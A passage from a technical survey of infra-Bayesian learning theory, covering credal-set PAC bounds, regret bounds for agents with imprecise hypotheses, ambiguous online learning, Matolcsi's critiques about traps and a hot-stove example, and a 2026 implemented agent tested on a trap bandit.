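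The learner then receives *n* independent examples from some distribution *P* in the credal set and picks, from a finite list of models, one with the fewest errors on them. In this field, "realizable" means that some model on the list makes no errors at all under *P*. In that case, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

*error rate of the chosen model under P ≤ [log(number of bad models) + log(1/δ)] / n*

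A bad model is one whose error rate exceeds the bound under at least one of the credal set's extreme distributions, those that are not mixtures of others. The classical theorem uses the number of all models instead of the number of bad ones. The proof adds up each bad model's chance of making no errors on the *n* examples, so having fewer bad models gives a smaller total.

The gain is small in Caprio and colleagues' experiments. With 100 models and 10 examples, the bound on the error rate falls from 0.760 to 0.745. With 500 examples, it falls from 0.01520 to 0.01516.

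If no model is perfect, the result concerns how much worse the chosen model is than the best one on the list:

*excess error rate ≤ √( 2 [log(number of bad models) + log(2/δ)] / n )*

Here the error shrinks with the square root of *n*, as in the classical theorem. A bad model is now one whose error rate on the examples differs too much from its true error rate under some extreme distribution. The set of bad models therefore depends on the examples, but the proof adds up these models' chances of misleading the learner, which is valid only for a set fixed in advance. The classical bound avoids this problem because it counts all the models.

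Both theorems concern a model chosen with examples from *P* and judged under *P*. If the model is judged under a different distribution in the credal set, the bound on its error rate increases by η, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions in the set assign to the same event. If the learner forms the set by contaminating a single distribution by 10%, η is 0.1, so the bound rises by ten errors per hundred cases.

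*Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (Cuzzolin, 2024) examines what could replace realizability if the learner wants a guarantee for the worst distribution in the set. One option is to require a model that is perfect under at least one distribution. The classical proof then fails, because the training examples may come from another distribution, under which that model makes errors. A stronger option is to require a perfect model for each distribution, though the model may differ between distributions.

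For a finite list of models, the stronger option implies that a single model is perfect under every distribution in the set. Suppose instead that every model made errors under at least one distribution. Take one such distribution for each model and average them all. The average is also in the set, because the set is convex, and every model makes errors under it. This contradicts the requirement that each distribution have a perfect model. Even when a single model is perfect under every distribution, the learner may not find it, because the training examples may not include the kinds of cases that matter under another distribution.

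Caprio and colleagues also assume that the credal set contains the distribution that produces the new data. They regard this as natural when the new task resembles the earlier ones, and they point to statistical tests that could check it, but they leave a guarantee for future work. A larger set makes the assumption more likely to hold but increases η. If the set contains every distribution, the assumption is certain to hold, but η is 1, and the bound for distributions other than *P* allows the model to be wrong every time.

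## Regret bounds for agents with imprecise hypotheses

An agent whose hypotheses describe only part of its world can hope to do as well as someone who knows which of those hypotheses are true, but not as well as someone who knows the whole truth. In 2024 Kosoy proved that the first is possible for a large class of one-step decisions. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) developed a more general theory in which a round can also be an episode of many steps.

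### The maxmin benchmark

In both works, each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every action. On each round the agent takes an action, and the outcome comes from some distribution in that action's set. Theorists call whatever picks the distribution "nature". The choice may change each round, depend on everything that has happened so far, and be as harmful to the agent as the set allows. A hypothesis is true if nature's choices always stay within its sets, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

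The maxmin value of a hypothesis is the highest lower expectation that any action has under it. Regret compares the agent's reward with this value:

*regret after N rounds = N × maxmin value − the lowest expected total reward that nature can impose while staying within the hypothesis*

For the coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, the hypotheses "0.4 to 0.9" and "0.55 to 0.65" are both true, with maxmin values of zero and 10 cents a flip. An agent with low regret for both must earn at least about 10 cents a flip. In general, low regret on every hypothesis means the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest maxmin value of any true hypothesis. Since betting on heads earns 20 cents a flip on average, an agent could have zero regret here and still miss half of the available profit.

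### Why not the best action in hindsight?

Theorists who study adversarial environments usually set a different benchmark, the single action that would have earned the most over all the rounds. This works well when the agent chooses among a few actions, where regret can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of rounds. It works poorly when each round is a long episode. Tian and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight is exponential in the length of an episode.

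A combination lock illustrates the problem. Suppose each episode consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and only one fixed sequence, unknown to the agent, earns a reward of 1. The others earn nothing, and the agent gets no hint before the end of the episode. The best policy in hindsight is to enter the right sequence every time. There are about a million sequences, so an agent needs about half a million episodes on average to find it. If the hypothesis also allows environments where no sequence earns a reward, the maxmin value is zero, and the agent has no regret relative to that value while it searches.

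Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues showed in 2022 that the difficulty of adversarial decision problems depends on the convex hull of the hypothesis class, which includes all mixtures of hypotheses. For example, each hypothesis might specify one of a million possible combinations for a lock. The agent can easily recognise the correct combination once it enters it. But under an even mixture of all the hypotheses, every combination has the same one-in-a-million chance of opening the lock, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

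One could also keep precise hypotheses and add a term to the regret bound for the distance between the truth and the nearest hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy object that such bounds typically require the hypothesis to be nearly right in every state, while realistic approximations often fail badly in some states.

### Traffic lights

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives its reward immediately. The standard theory of stochastic bandits assumes that each action's rewards always come from the same distribution. Adversarial bandit theory drops this assumption, but if there are infinitely many actions, it must assume that the reward in each round varies in a regular way with the action, for example linearly.

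Kosoy's example of a problem that fits neither theory is setting a city's traffic lights every day. Traffic depends on the weather, on events around the city and on how drivers have reacted to earlier settings, so its distribution isn't fixed. A slightly longer red light might also make many drivers change their route at once, so the reward needn't vary regularly with the setting. Imprecise bandits require only that the credal set vary regularly with the setting, and the distribution can change arbitrarily within that set.

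In a simplified city, one road leads from a residential area to the beach and another to the cinema. A third road crosses both. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of leisure trips are constant, but the split between beach and cinema is unpredictable. If a traffic light is red for *r* seconds and green for *g* seconds, a driver meets a red light with probability *r*/(*r* + *g*) and then waits *r*/2 seconds on average, so the expected wait is *r*²/(2(*r* + *g*)) seconds.

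Suppose there is one unit of leisure traffic a day and 0.1 units of crossing traffic, and red lights on the leisure roads last 20 seconds. The total waiting time for three possible settings is:

| Green light on the leisure roads | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds on both | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 seconds on both | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 30 seconds on the beach road, 20 on the cinema road | 5.4 | 6.4 |

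Of these three, the maxmin choice is 30 seconds on both roads. If everyone happens to go to the beach, the last setting looks better in hindsight. But the agent can't tell from such data whether drivers would have switched to the cinema under that setting, and it doesn't need to know this to meet the maxmin benchmark.

### Learning through optimism

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, adapts a standard method for stochastic bandits. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and selects the most optimistic one, the one with the highest maxmin value. It repeats the best action under that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set substantially. It then discards the hypotheses that don't fit and starts again with the most optimistic one that remains.

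Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the crossing traffic is 0.1 or 0.3 units. At 0.1, the best of the three settings is 30 seconds of green on both leisure roads, which guarantees a total wait of at most 5.8. At 0.3, the best is 20 seconds on both, which guarantees at most 8.0. The agent starts by assuming 0.1, because that hypothesis has the lower guaranteed wait, and sets 30 seconds on both. If it is right, the wait averages 5.8. If the crossing traffic is really 0.3, the wait averages 9.4, which is 1.4 a day worse than with the 20-second setting. But the daily counts on the crossing road then average about 0.3, so the agent soon drops the false hypothesis.

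Optimism works here for the same reason as in ordinary bandits. As long as the rewards keep up with the promised value, there is no regret. If they fall short for long enough, the average outcome must lie outside what the hypothesis allows, so the agent learns that the hypothesis is wrong. To learn this, the agent must observe the outcome as well as the reward, which in this example means counting the cars on each road.

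The main theorem bounds the regret after *N* rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with *N*, the bound is of the order

*(R / S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √N*

Here *Z* is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, and *W* is the number of independent linear equations each hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome. The traffic example has two such equations, one for leisure trips and one for crossing traffic. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound, so it can be infinite. The average regret per round halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

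*S* stands for sine, and measures the angle at which a hypothesis cuts through the set of possible outcomes. If that set is a disc of radius 1 and the hypothesis is a straight line across it, the allowed expected outcomes are the points on the line inside the disc. When the line barely crosses the disc, a point on the line can be just outside the disc but comparatively far from every allowed outcome. A small error in the data can then cause a much larger error about what nature can do. *S* is the smallest ratio of such a point's distance from the disc to its distance from the nearest allowed outcome. For a line at distance *d* from the centre, *S* is √(1 − *d*²), which is 0.8 for *d* = 0.6 but only 0.14 for *d* = 0.99.

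*R* is similar to the condition number of a matrix, which is the ratio of the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector to the smallest. When *R* is large, the equations are far more sensitive in some directions than in others, and most actions may give the agent hardly any information about the parameter that matters.

Both numbers are small in some natural problems. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month. The chance of symptom A depends on the dose and one unknown number. Nobody understands symptom B, so the hypotheses don't specify its probability. The chance of symptom C depends on the dose, which of A and B are present, and four more unknown numbers. For problems of this kind, where each hypothesis fixes some probabilities in a sequence given what came before, *S* is 1 and *R* is at most four times the length of the sequence, or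 12 for the three symptoms here.

### When learning is faster or slower

The agent learns much faster if it can always tell from the outcomes that it chose wrongly. Suppose the reward guaranteed under one hypothesis is at least as high as under another, but the first hypothesis's best action is a poor choice if the second is true. Kosoy calls *g* the gap if, in every such case, the outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that action are at least *g* apart. With a positive gap, the regret grows only with the logarithm of *N*. The two hypotheses about crossing traffic have a positive gap because no average count fits both.

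The classical gap is the difference in expected reward between the best action and the next best. A comparable condition in the imprecise case is that the highest expected reward of a worse action is below the guaranteed reward of the best one. Some repeated games against an opponent with unknown payoffs have a gap in Kosoy's sense, so regret in them can be logarithmic, where earlier methods guaranteed only √*N*.

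Kosoy's lower bounds show that some dependence on *Z*, *S* and *R* is unavoidable. In ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case, regret can be proportional to *Z*√*N* whatever the algorithm. A bound proportional to √*N* must also grow at least roughly as 1/√*S*, and at least as the cube root of *R*. In the example used to prove the dependence on *R*, regret is proportional to *N* if *R* is as large as *N*^1.5, so the agent effectively learns nothing.

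In the example for *S*, the hypotheses turn from equations into inequalities as *S* approaches zero, and each inequality only places the expected outcome on one side of a plane. With a *D*-dimensional space of actions, the regret is then at least of the order *N*^((*D* − 3)/(*D* − 1)), or *N*^0.9 for *D* = 21. Inequalities are a natural way to express partial knowledge, but they are slow to learn when there are infinitely many actions, so Kosoy's main theorem allows only equations.

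### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy drop the restriction to equations and look for a general measure of how hard a hypothesis class is to learn. They start from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for precise hypotheses. In every round, a good agent should either earn nearly as much reward as possible or learn something. The coefficient measures how much reward the agent could still be losing under hypotheses that its actions barely test.

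To adapt it, one needs to know how far an estimate is from an imprecise hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy use a one-sided distance between sets:

*distance from set A to set B = the maximum, over p in A, of the minimum, over q in B, of the distance between p and q*

The distance between two single distributions is the Hellinger distance, whose square is half the sum of (√*p* − √*q*)² over all outcomes. If an agent estimates a coin's chance of heads at 0.6, the distance from its estimate to the hypothesis "0.4 to 0.9" is zero, because the hypothesis includes 0.6. The distance from the hypothesis to the estimate is 0.26, because the hypothesis also includes 0.9. Only the distance from the estimate to the hypothesis matters for learning, because no data from a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads could refute the hypothesis.

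Their version, the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, depends on a tolerance ε. The agent picks a probability for each action. An imaginary critic then spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the hypotheses, so as to maximise

*the weighted average of [maxmin value of the hypothesis − the agent's estimated reward]*

The critic must keep the weighted average squared distance from the estimate to the hypotheses at or below ε². The coefficient is the lowest value the agent can hold the critic to. It is called fuzzy because a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance can still receive a weight of one half.

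Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under one hypothesis, the risky action succeeds at least 70% of the time. The other hypothesis leaves its chance of success open. The agent currently estimates the chance at 40%, so taking the risky action with probability *q* lowers its estimated expected reward by 0.1*q*. If it never takes the risky action, it can't find out whether it is missing the extra expected reward of at least 0.2 that it would get under the first hypothesis.

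The squared distance from the estimate to that hypothesis is 0.0466 when the agent takes the risky action and zero when it doesn't. The critic can therefore give the hypothesis a weight of at most ε²/(0.0466*q*). With ε² = 0.001, the coefficient is the minimum over *q* of

*0.1q + 0.2 × 0.0215/q*

The agent does best by taking the risky action about 21% of the time, which gives a value of 0.041. For small ε, the value is about 1.3ε. The agent needs less exploration as the tolerance shrinks.

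### A prediction market as the estimator

The agent also needs a source of estimates. Appel and Kosoy use a betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 forecasting paper, with one bettor for each hypothesis. After outcome *o*, a bettor's wealth is multiplied by

*√(q(o) / p(o)) + the squared distance between p and q*

where *p* is the market's distribution and *q* is the closest distribution to it that the bettor's hypothesis allows. If the market gives heads a chance of 0.6, the bettor for "0.65 to 0.8" uses 0.65. It gains 4.2% on heads and loses 6.3% on tails, so it breaks even on average if the market is right and gains about 1% a flip if the true chance is 0.7. The bettor for "0.4 to 0.9" agrees with the market, so *q* equals *p* and its wealth doesn't change.

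Because the bettors' total wealth is fixed, the market's odds can't stay far from a true hypothesis for long. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected squared distances from the estimates to a true hypothesis add up to at most

*log(2 × number of hypotheses / δ)*

over all the rounds. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this is 12.2, however long the agent plays. A Bayesian with precise hypotheses has nearly the same guarantee.

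Imprecise hypotheses also allow an agent to overestimate its reward even when its predictions fit a true hypothesis. Suppose a true hypothesis puts an action's average reward at 0.7 or more, the actual average is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction fits the hypothesis, but the agent receives less reward than it expects. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. This limits the total overestimate to the order of √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds.

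If the class is infinite, one can choose a finite number of representative hypotheses and widen each slightly, so that every hypothesis in the class lies inside one of the widened ones. A precise learner couldn't do this, because widening turns even a single distribution into a set of distributions.

### Which classes are learnable

On each round, the full algorithm gets an estimate from the market, picks the action probabilities that minimise the coefficient, and drops hypotheses that have accumulated too much distance from the estimates. With probability-of-failure parameter δ, its regret is at most

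*2T × (coefficient at tolerance ε) + (total overestimate of rewards) + 2Tδ*

where ε² is the limit on the total squared distance divided by *T*. That limit grows slowly or not at all, so ε shrinks roughly as 1/√*T*. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, as in the example with the risky action, the regret is of order √*T* up to logarithms.

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret below a constant times *T*^*p* for some *p* less than 1, whichever hypothesis is true. They prove that a class is learnable if its coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and a good enough estimator exists. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class in this sense. Between these results there is still a large gap in the rates:

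| The coefficient shrinks as | Regret the algorithm achieves | Regret no algorithm can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| ε | *T*^(1/2) | the theorem gives no bound |
| ε^(1/2) | *T*^(3/4) | *T*^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | *T*^(5/6) | *T*^(3/4) |

The general theory improves on Kosoy's result for linear bandits by replacing the factor *Z*² with *Z*, which makes the bound ten times smaller for a ten-dimensional class. The new bound grows linearly with the dimension, as do the best bounds for ordinary linear bandits.

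It also covers robust Markov decision processes that the agent has to learn from scratch. Most earlier work on these assumed that the agent trains in a simulator and that the real world stays within a certain distance of it. Appel and Kosoy's agent learns directly from the world. With *T* episodes of *H* steps, *A* actions and *S* states (*S* no longer stands for the sine), they compare:

| Source | Regret bound, up to logarithms |
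|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3) |
| Appel and Kosoy | *H*√(*S*³*AT*) |

One factor of *H* in the older bound is there because Tian and colleagues didn't limit the total reward per episode to 1. If we remove it from the older bound and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once *T* exceeds *S*⁷*A*. For ten states, five actions and ten steps, that happens after 50 million episodes, when both bounds allow an average regret of 0.1 per episode. After 5 billion episodes, the new bound is 0.01 and the old one is about 0.02, so the improvement is mainly of theoretical interest for now.

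The proof replaces each robust decision process with a simpler hypothesis, which leaves the agent less to learn. The simpler hypothesis has one recommended action for each state at each step. It sets only a lower limit on the expected sum of that action's immediate reward and a value assigned to the next state, and it doesn't constrain other actions. If the original process is a true hypothesis, so is the simpler one, and an agent with low regret on the simpler one has low regret on the original. Inequalities like these greatly increased regret in Kosoy's bandits, but here the numbers of states and actions are finite and the bound grows with both.

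None of these algorithms is computationally efficient. Kosoy analyzed IUCB without considering computing time, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √*T* in robust decision processes. Such an algorithm exists for two-player games in which the agent sees its opponent's actions, but if the opponent stands for everything the agent can't model, there may be no such actions to see.

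### Infra-Bayes optimality

These algorithms have no prior over hypotheses that tells them what to maximise. An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior can instead rank each policy by

*the prior-weighted average, over hypotheses, of the policy's lower expected reward*

A policy with the highest such value is called infra-Bayes optimal. At least one exists if there are finitely many actions and observations and the payoff is continuous.

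Infra-Bayes optimal policies provably learn any learnable countable class of imprecise hypotheses, as long as the prior gives every hypothesis in the class positive weight. To define learnability, let γ be the discount factor, so that the distant future matters more as γ approaches 1, and scale the total discounted reward to lie between 0 and 1. A class is learnable if there are policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero for every hypothesis in the class as γ approaches 1.

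The proof is short. Finitely many hypotheses hold almost all of the prior weight, so the average regret of the policies that learn the class goes to zero. The optimal policies have an average regret no higher than that. Regret is never negative on any hypothesis, so the regret on one hypothesis can't exceed the average regret divided by that hypothesis's weight. If the average regret is 0.001 and a hypothesis has a weight of 0.01, the regret on that hypothesis is at most 0.1.

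The theorem doesn't bound how quickly the agent learns, and it requires the class of hypotheses to be learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that a class is not learnable if it consists of the two environments in which the first step leads permanently to heaven or to hell. Making the hypotheses imprecise doesn't remove this trap.

### Predicting without probabilities

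The same ideas apply to prediction. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that predicts a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Each hypothesis gives a set of allowed labels for every situation, with no probabilities. For example, physics and a car's design limit where the car can be a moment from now, but they don't determine what the driver will do. In a Python file that begins "2=", the next character has to be another equals sign, but several characters can follow "2==".

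A prediction is correct if it contains the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. The learner can therefore be overconfident, by leaving out the label that occurs, or underconfident, by including one that the true hypothesis rules out. It detects the first kind of mistake but may never detect the second.

Kosoy proves that, for any hypothesis class with finitely many labels, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in *N* rounds either stays below a constant, grows as √*N* up to logarithmic factors, or equals *N*. Ordinary online learning has only the constant and linear cases.

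A simple class shows where the √*N* comes from. Every situation is a whole number, and the label is 0 or 1. For one unknown number, only the label 1 is allowed. For all others, both labels are allowed. Suppose the learner predicts "0 or 1" for a number until that number has come up √*N* times, always with the label 1, and from then on predicts "1" until it sees a 0. It is underconfident at most √*N* times, all on the unknown number. It is overconfident at most once per ordinary number, and only after that number has come up √*N* times, so this also happens at most √*N* times. In 10,000 rounds, it makes at most 200 mistakes. A learner that saw the full set of allowed labels after each round would make only one mistake.

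The lack of feedback also makes large hypothesis classes harder to learn. With 1,024 hypotheses, an ordinary online learner can make at most ten mistakes, because each mistake can eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses. An ambiguous learner may make as many as 1,023 mistakes if the data sequence is long enough.

In Kosoy's bandit results, the agent can ignore whatever doesn't affect its reward, but here it must match the true hypothesis on every prediction. All the theorems still assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Kosoy's first attempts to drop this assumption suggest that the classical methods for non-realizable data don't carry over.

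The four kinds of learner now compare as follows:

| Learner | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with precise hypotheses | The prior gives the true environment positive weight | Forecasts converge to the true probabilities along the course of action the agent follows |
| Agent that conditions every distribution in a credal set | The set contains the true distribution, and observations have positive lower probability | The updated interval always contains the true conditional probability, but may never narrow |
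| Agent that keeps only well-supported precise hypotheses | The true hypothesis has positive prior weight, and the threshold is low enough to keep it | With high probability, the true hypothesis stays in the set, so the worst case over the set is a valid lower limit on expected reward |
| Agent that learns imprecise hypotheses | At least one hypothesis is true of the part of the world it describes, and the class is learnable | Average reward approaches or exceeds the highest maxmin value of any true hypothesis |

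## What the guarantees assume, and how they have been tested and criticised

An agent with imprecise hypotheses doesn't need a complete description of its world, but at least one of its hypotheses still has to be true, which is a weaker form of realizability. This requirement can be very light, because the simplified hypotheses that Appel and Kosoy use for robust decision processes constrain only one action in each state. But a theorem about learning can't establish that any useful hypothesis is true, because that depends on the world.

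A designer can always meet the requirement by including the hypothesis that allows everything, but that hypothesis guarantees very little. Suppose a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads on every flip, and the agent can bet a dollar on either side or decline:

| Chance of heads under the hypothesis | Winnings it promises per flip | True of this coin? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 10 cents | yes |
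| 0.59 to 0.61 | 18 cents | yes |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 30 cents | no |
| 0.2 to 0.35 | 30 cents | no |

Narrower hypotheses give stronger guarantees but are more likely to be wrong. Some errors are harmless. An agent that relies on the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.65 to 0.75 bets on heads and wins 20 cents a flip on average instead of the guaranteed 30, but one that relies on a range of 0.2 to 0.35 bets on tails and loses an average of 20 cents a flip until the data refute the hypothesis.

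If every informative hypothesis is false, the regret theorems guarantee only what the agent could secure with no knowledge. In the coin example, this is zero, because the agent can decline to bet. An agent with no safe option may be guaranteed only the lowest possible reward. If the hypothesis class doesn't include the hypothesis that allows everything, the theorems guarantee nothing, and an algorithm that discards refuted hypotheses may have none left to act on.

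### Prior weights on imprecise hypotheses

Infra-Bayesians often give their hypotheses prior weights. Readers of Gelb's 2025 introduction to credal sets asked what could justify these weights if the true environment is outside the hypothesis class. Kosoy replied that the class probably contains an informative hypothesis that is a coarser version of the truth. One can imagine starting with a simplicity prior over complete descriptions of the world, which would take far too much computation to use. Each description is then replaced with a manageable hypothesis that leaves out the difficult parts, and the weights carry over.

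These weights can't be the probabilities that each hypothesis is the one true one, because several may be true at once, as three are in the table. Kosoy's other justification avoids this problem by treating a hypothesis's weight as how much the agent's regret on it counts. Complex hypotheses usually take longer to learn, so a designer can give them less weight and tolerate more regret on them. The weights are also optional, since Kosoy's regret bounds don't depend on them. The second justification seems safer because it requires no judgement about how likely anything is, though the designer must still decide which regularities matter most.

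Vinayak Pathak suggested a different use for credal sets. The agent's hypotheses would still be complete environments, and its regret would still be measured against an agent that knew the true one. The credal set would contain priors over those environments. This would be a middle way between requiring low regret in every environment and requiring low average regret under one prior. Kosoy objected that the proposal doesn't address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed.

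Suppose the coin's chance of heads switches at random between 0.4 and 0.9. Someone who knew the chance before each flip would win an average of 50 cents by betting on tails at 0.4 and heads at 0.9. Anyone else can average at most 30 cents, by always betting on heads. If the benchmark is the 50-cent average, an agent can't achieve low regret when its class includes every sequence of such switches, and it has no guarantee if its class leaves them out and they occur. The maxmin benchmark for "0.4 to 0.9" is zero, which an agent can reach without predicting the switches.

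### Good luck and a hot stove

David Matolcsi, a mathematician who had studied the theory for several months with Kosoy as his mentor, published two critical essays in February 2023. The more technical one, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, examines whether low regret on a class of hypotheses leads to sensible behaviour in environments outside that class.

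Several of its examples can be combined into one. The agent loses 3 on each rainy day and 1 each time it touches a hot stove. Its actions don't affect the weather. Its policy is to touch the stove every day for as long as the weather alternates between dry and wet, and to stop for good at the first exception.

First suppose the agent is an ordinary learner whose hypotheses all give rain a fixed daily chance. Under any of these hypotheses, the pattern breaks after at most about 2.2 burns on average, so the policy has very low regret on the whole class. But if the weather actually alternates, the agent burns its hand every day for ever.

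Adding alternating weather to the class would fix this case but not the general problem. For example, rain might fall only on square-free days, those whose number is not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1. This pattern is regular, but an agent that considers only environments with finitely many states gives it almost no probability. The agent can have low regret on its class and still touch the stove whenever it sees that pattern.

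With imprecise hypotheses, the same policy can still have low regret. Suppose the only true hypothesis is that the chance of rain each day is anywhere from 0 to 1. In the worst case it rains every day, for a daily loss of 3. If the weather alternates and the agent burns its hand daily, its average loss is 1.5 from the rain plus 1 from the burns, or 2.5. This is better than the guaranteed 3, so the agent has no regret, although it could reduce its average loss to 1.5 by leaving the stove alone.

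A more informative hypothesis helps. Let the class include "no rain on days divisible by 4 or 9, and anything on the other days". This is true of the square-free weather and allows rain on at most two-thirds of days, so its worst case costs 2 a day. Rain on the square-free days alone costs about 1.82. Touching the stove every day would raise this to 2.82, well above 2, so an agent with low regret can't do it. In general, for long-run averages,

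*largest shortfall that low regret allows = best reward available in the real environment − highest maxmin value of any true hypothesis*

Here the shortfall is 0.18 a day, so the agent can touch the stove on at most about 18% of days. The hypothesis has to account for most of the agent's good luck, but it doesn't have to describe the weather exactly.

Matolcsi admits that a policy with such a specific flaw is contrived. Choosing the best policy for a given prior can remove the flaw. A Bayesian that is certain its actions don't affect the weather never touches the stove, as long as some hypothesis in its prior gives every finite weather record a positive probability. An agent without that certainty can still be fooled. Suppose the wet and dry days spell out a promise in Morse code that a long dry spell will follow if the agent keeps touching the stove until a certain day. That day passes without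 the dry spell, and the weather then spells out another promise. With an unfortunate prior, either a Bayesian or an infra-Bayesian agent keeps complying for a substantial fraction of its expected lifetime. A simplicity prior might protect both, since the opposite promise is about as simple.

Matolcsi also describes an agent that has learned that the stove burns. On an ordinary bad day it leaves the stove alone. If the sun comes out and it finds a coin in its pocket, however, it has had more good luck than any of its hypotheses predicted, so it can touch the stove and still have low regret. Kosoy replied that touching the stove would be exploration, which every learner needs, and that early chemists' experiments probably looked foolish too. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already explored, and that good weather shouldn't lead it to disregard what it had learned.

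Kosoy then agreed that a regret bound alone doesn't rule out this behaviour, but argued that natural algorithms would avoid it. An algorithm that picks a plausible hypothesis and follows a sensible best policy for it would touch the stove only if doing so were beneficial under that hypothesis. To make "sensible" precise, Kosoy considered policies that remain optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. With noise, some dry days occur even in the worst case, and on those days a burn has no offsetting benefit.

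This stronger requirement has its own problem. "Anything can happen" includes narrower possibilities, such as that touching the stove after a dry day brings another dry day. If that were true, touching it could be the best policy. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a sufficiently rich prior can never rule out touching the stove, because doing so might always have some undiscovered benefit. Kosoy is probably right about natural algorithms, but Matolcsi is right about the theorem, since a bound on total reward doesn't guarantee that any individual action is sensible.

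One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that also limit bad luck, such as "the stove burns, and everything else gives an average loss of at most 1.5 a day". Matolcsi objects that the average needs a time period. If the period is fixed, longer and longer wet spells will eventually refute the hypothesis. If it is the agent's whole lifetime, hypotheses must be allowed to depend on its length, and the class may stop being learnable. One such hypothesis might be that the stove burns for the first half of the agent's life and then turns things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove.

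### Irreversible mistakes

Both classical and infra-Bayesian guarantees have to assume there are no traps. One of Kosoy's learnability theorems covers imprecise environments with finitely many hidden states. It requires that the agent be able to get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever nature does within the hypothesis, which rules out environments where the agent can die.

Suppose a familiar lever gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. A new lever gives 0.6 per step, unless it is a trap, in which case pulling it once ends all reward. If the agent gives the trap a prior weight of *w*, the new lever's expected reward is (1 − *w*) × 0.6 per step, so the agent pulls it only if *w* is below 1/6. Nothing the agent learns from the familiar lever can correct *w*. If a single imprecise hypothesis leaves open whether the new lever is a trap, the lever's worst-case reward is zero,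 and an agent that relies on this hypothesis never pulls it.

Matolcsi considers traps the most serious weakness of AIXI as a model of real agents, and points out that infra-Bayesianism wasn't designed to deal with them. One possible protection is to hand risky decisions to a human mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does, but their proofs require the true model to have positive prior weight.

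### The first implemented agent

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues presented a working infra-Bayesian agent for repeated one-step decisions with finitely many outcomes. The agent stores the corners of its set of a-measures and, for each lever or "arm", the number of pulls and rewards. At every step it computes the worst-case expected reward of each policy in a grid that includes random policies, acts on the best one, and then applies the infra-Bayesian update. With only one a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed test problems, as it should in theory.

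The most informative experiment is the "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, it has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe that loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but none for whether the world is risky. It is compared with Bayesian agents that have a prior probability for a risky world. Regret is measured against an agent that knows the true world.

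| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | greedy Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

A "greedy" Bayesian always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior. Its catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

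These regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. That arm then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in mostly risky worlds equals the regret from a single pull of the trapped arm. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled that arm 99 times. Whenever the agent has evidence that one arm gives higher rewards, it prefers the other, because the better arm is the one that might be trapped.

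By the same arithmetic, a Bayesian that knows which arm gives more reward will avoid that arm if it assigns a probability above 4% to the world being risky, since 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. Only a prior below that threshold leads to the disaster, so even odds between safe and risky would have made a Bayesian cautious too. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need such a probability, but for the same reason it would stay cautious even if only one world in a billion were risky.

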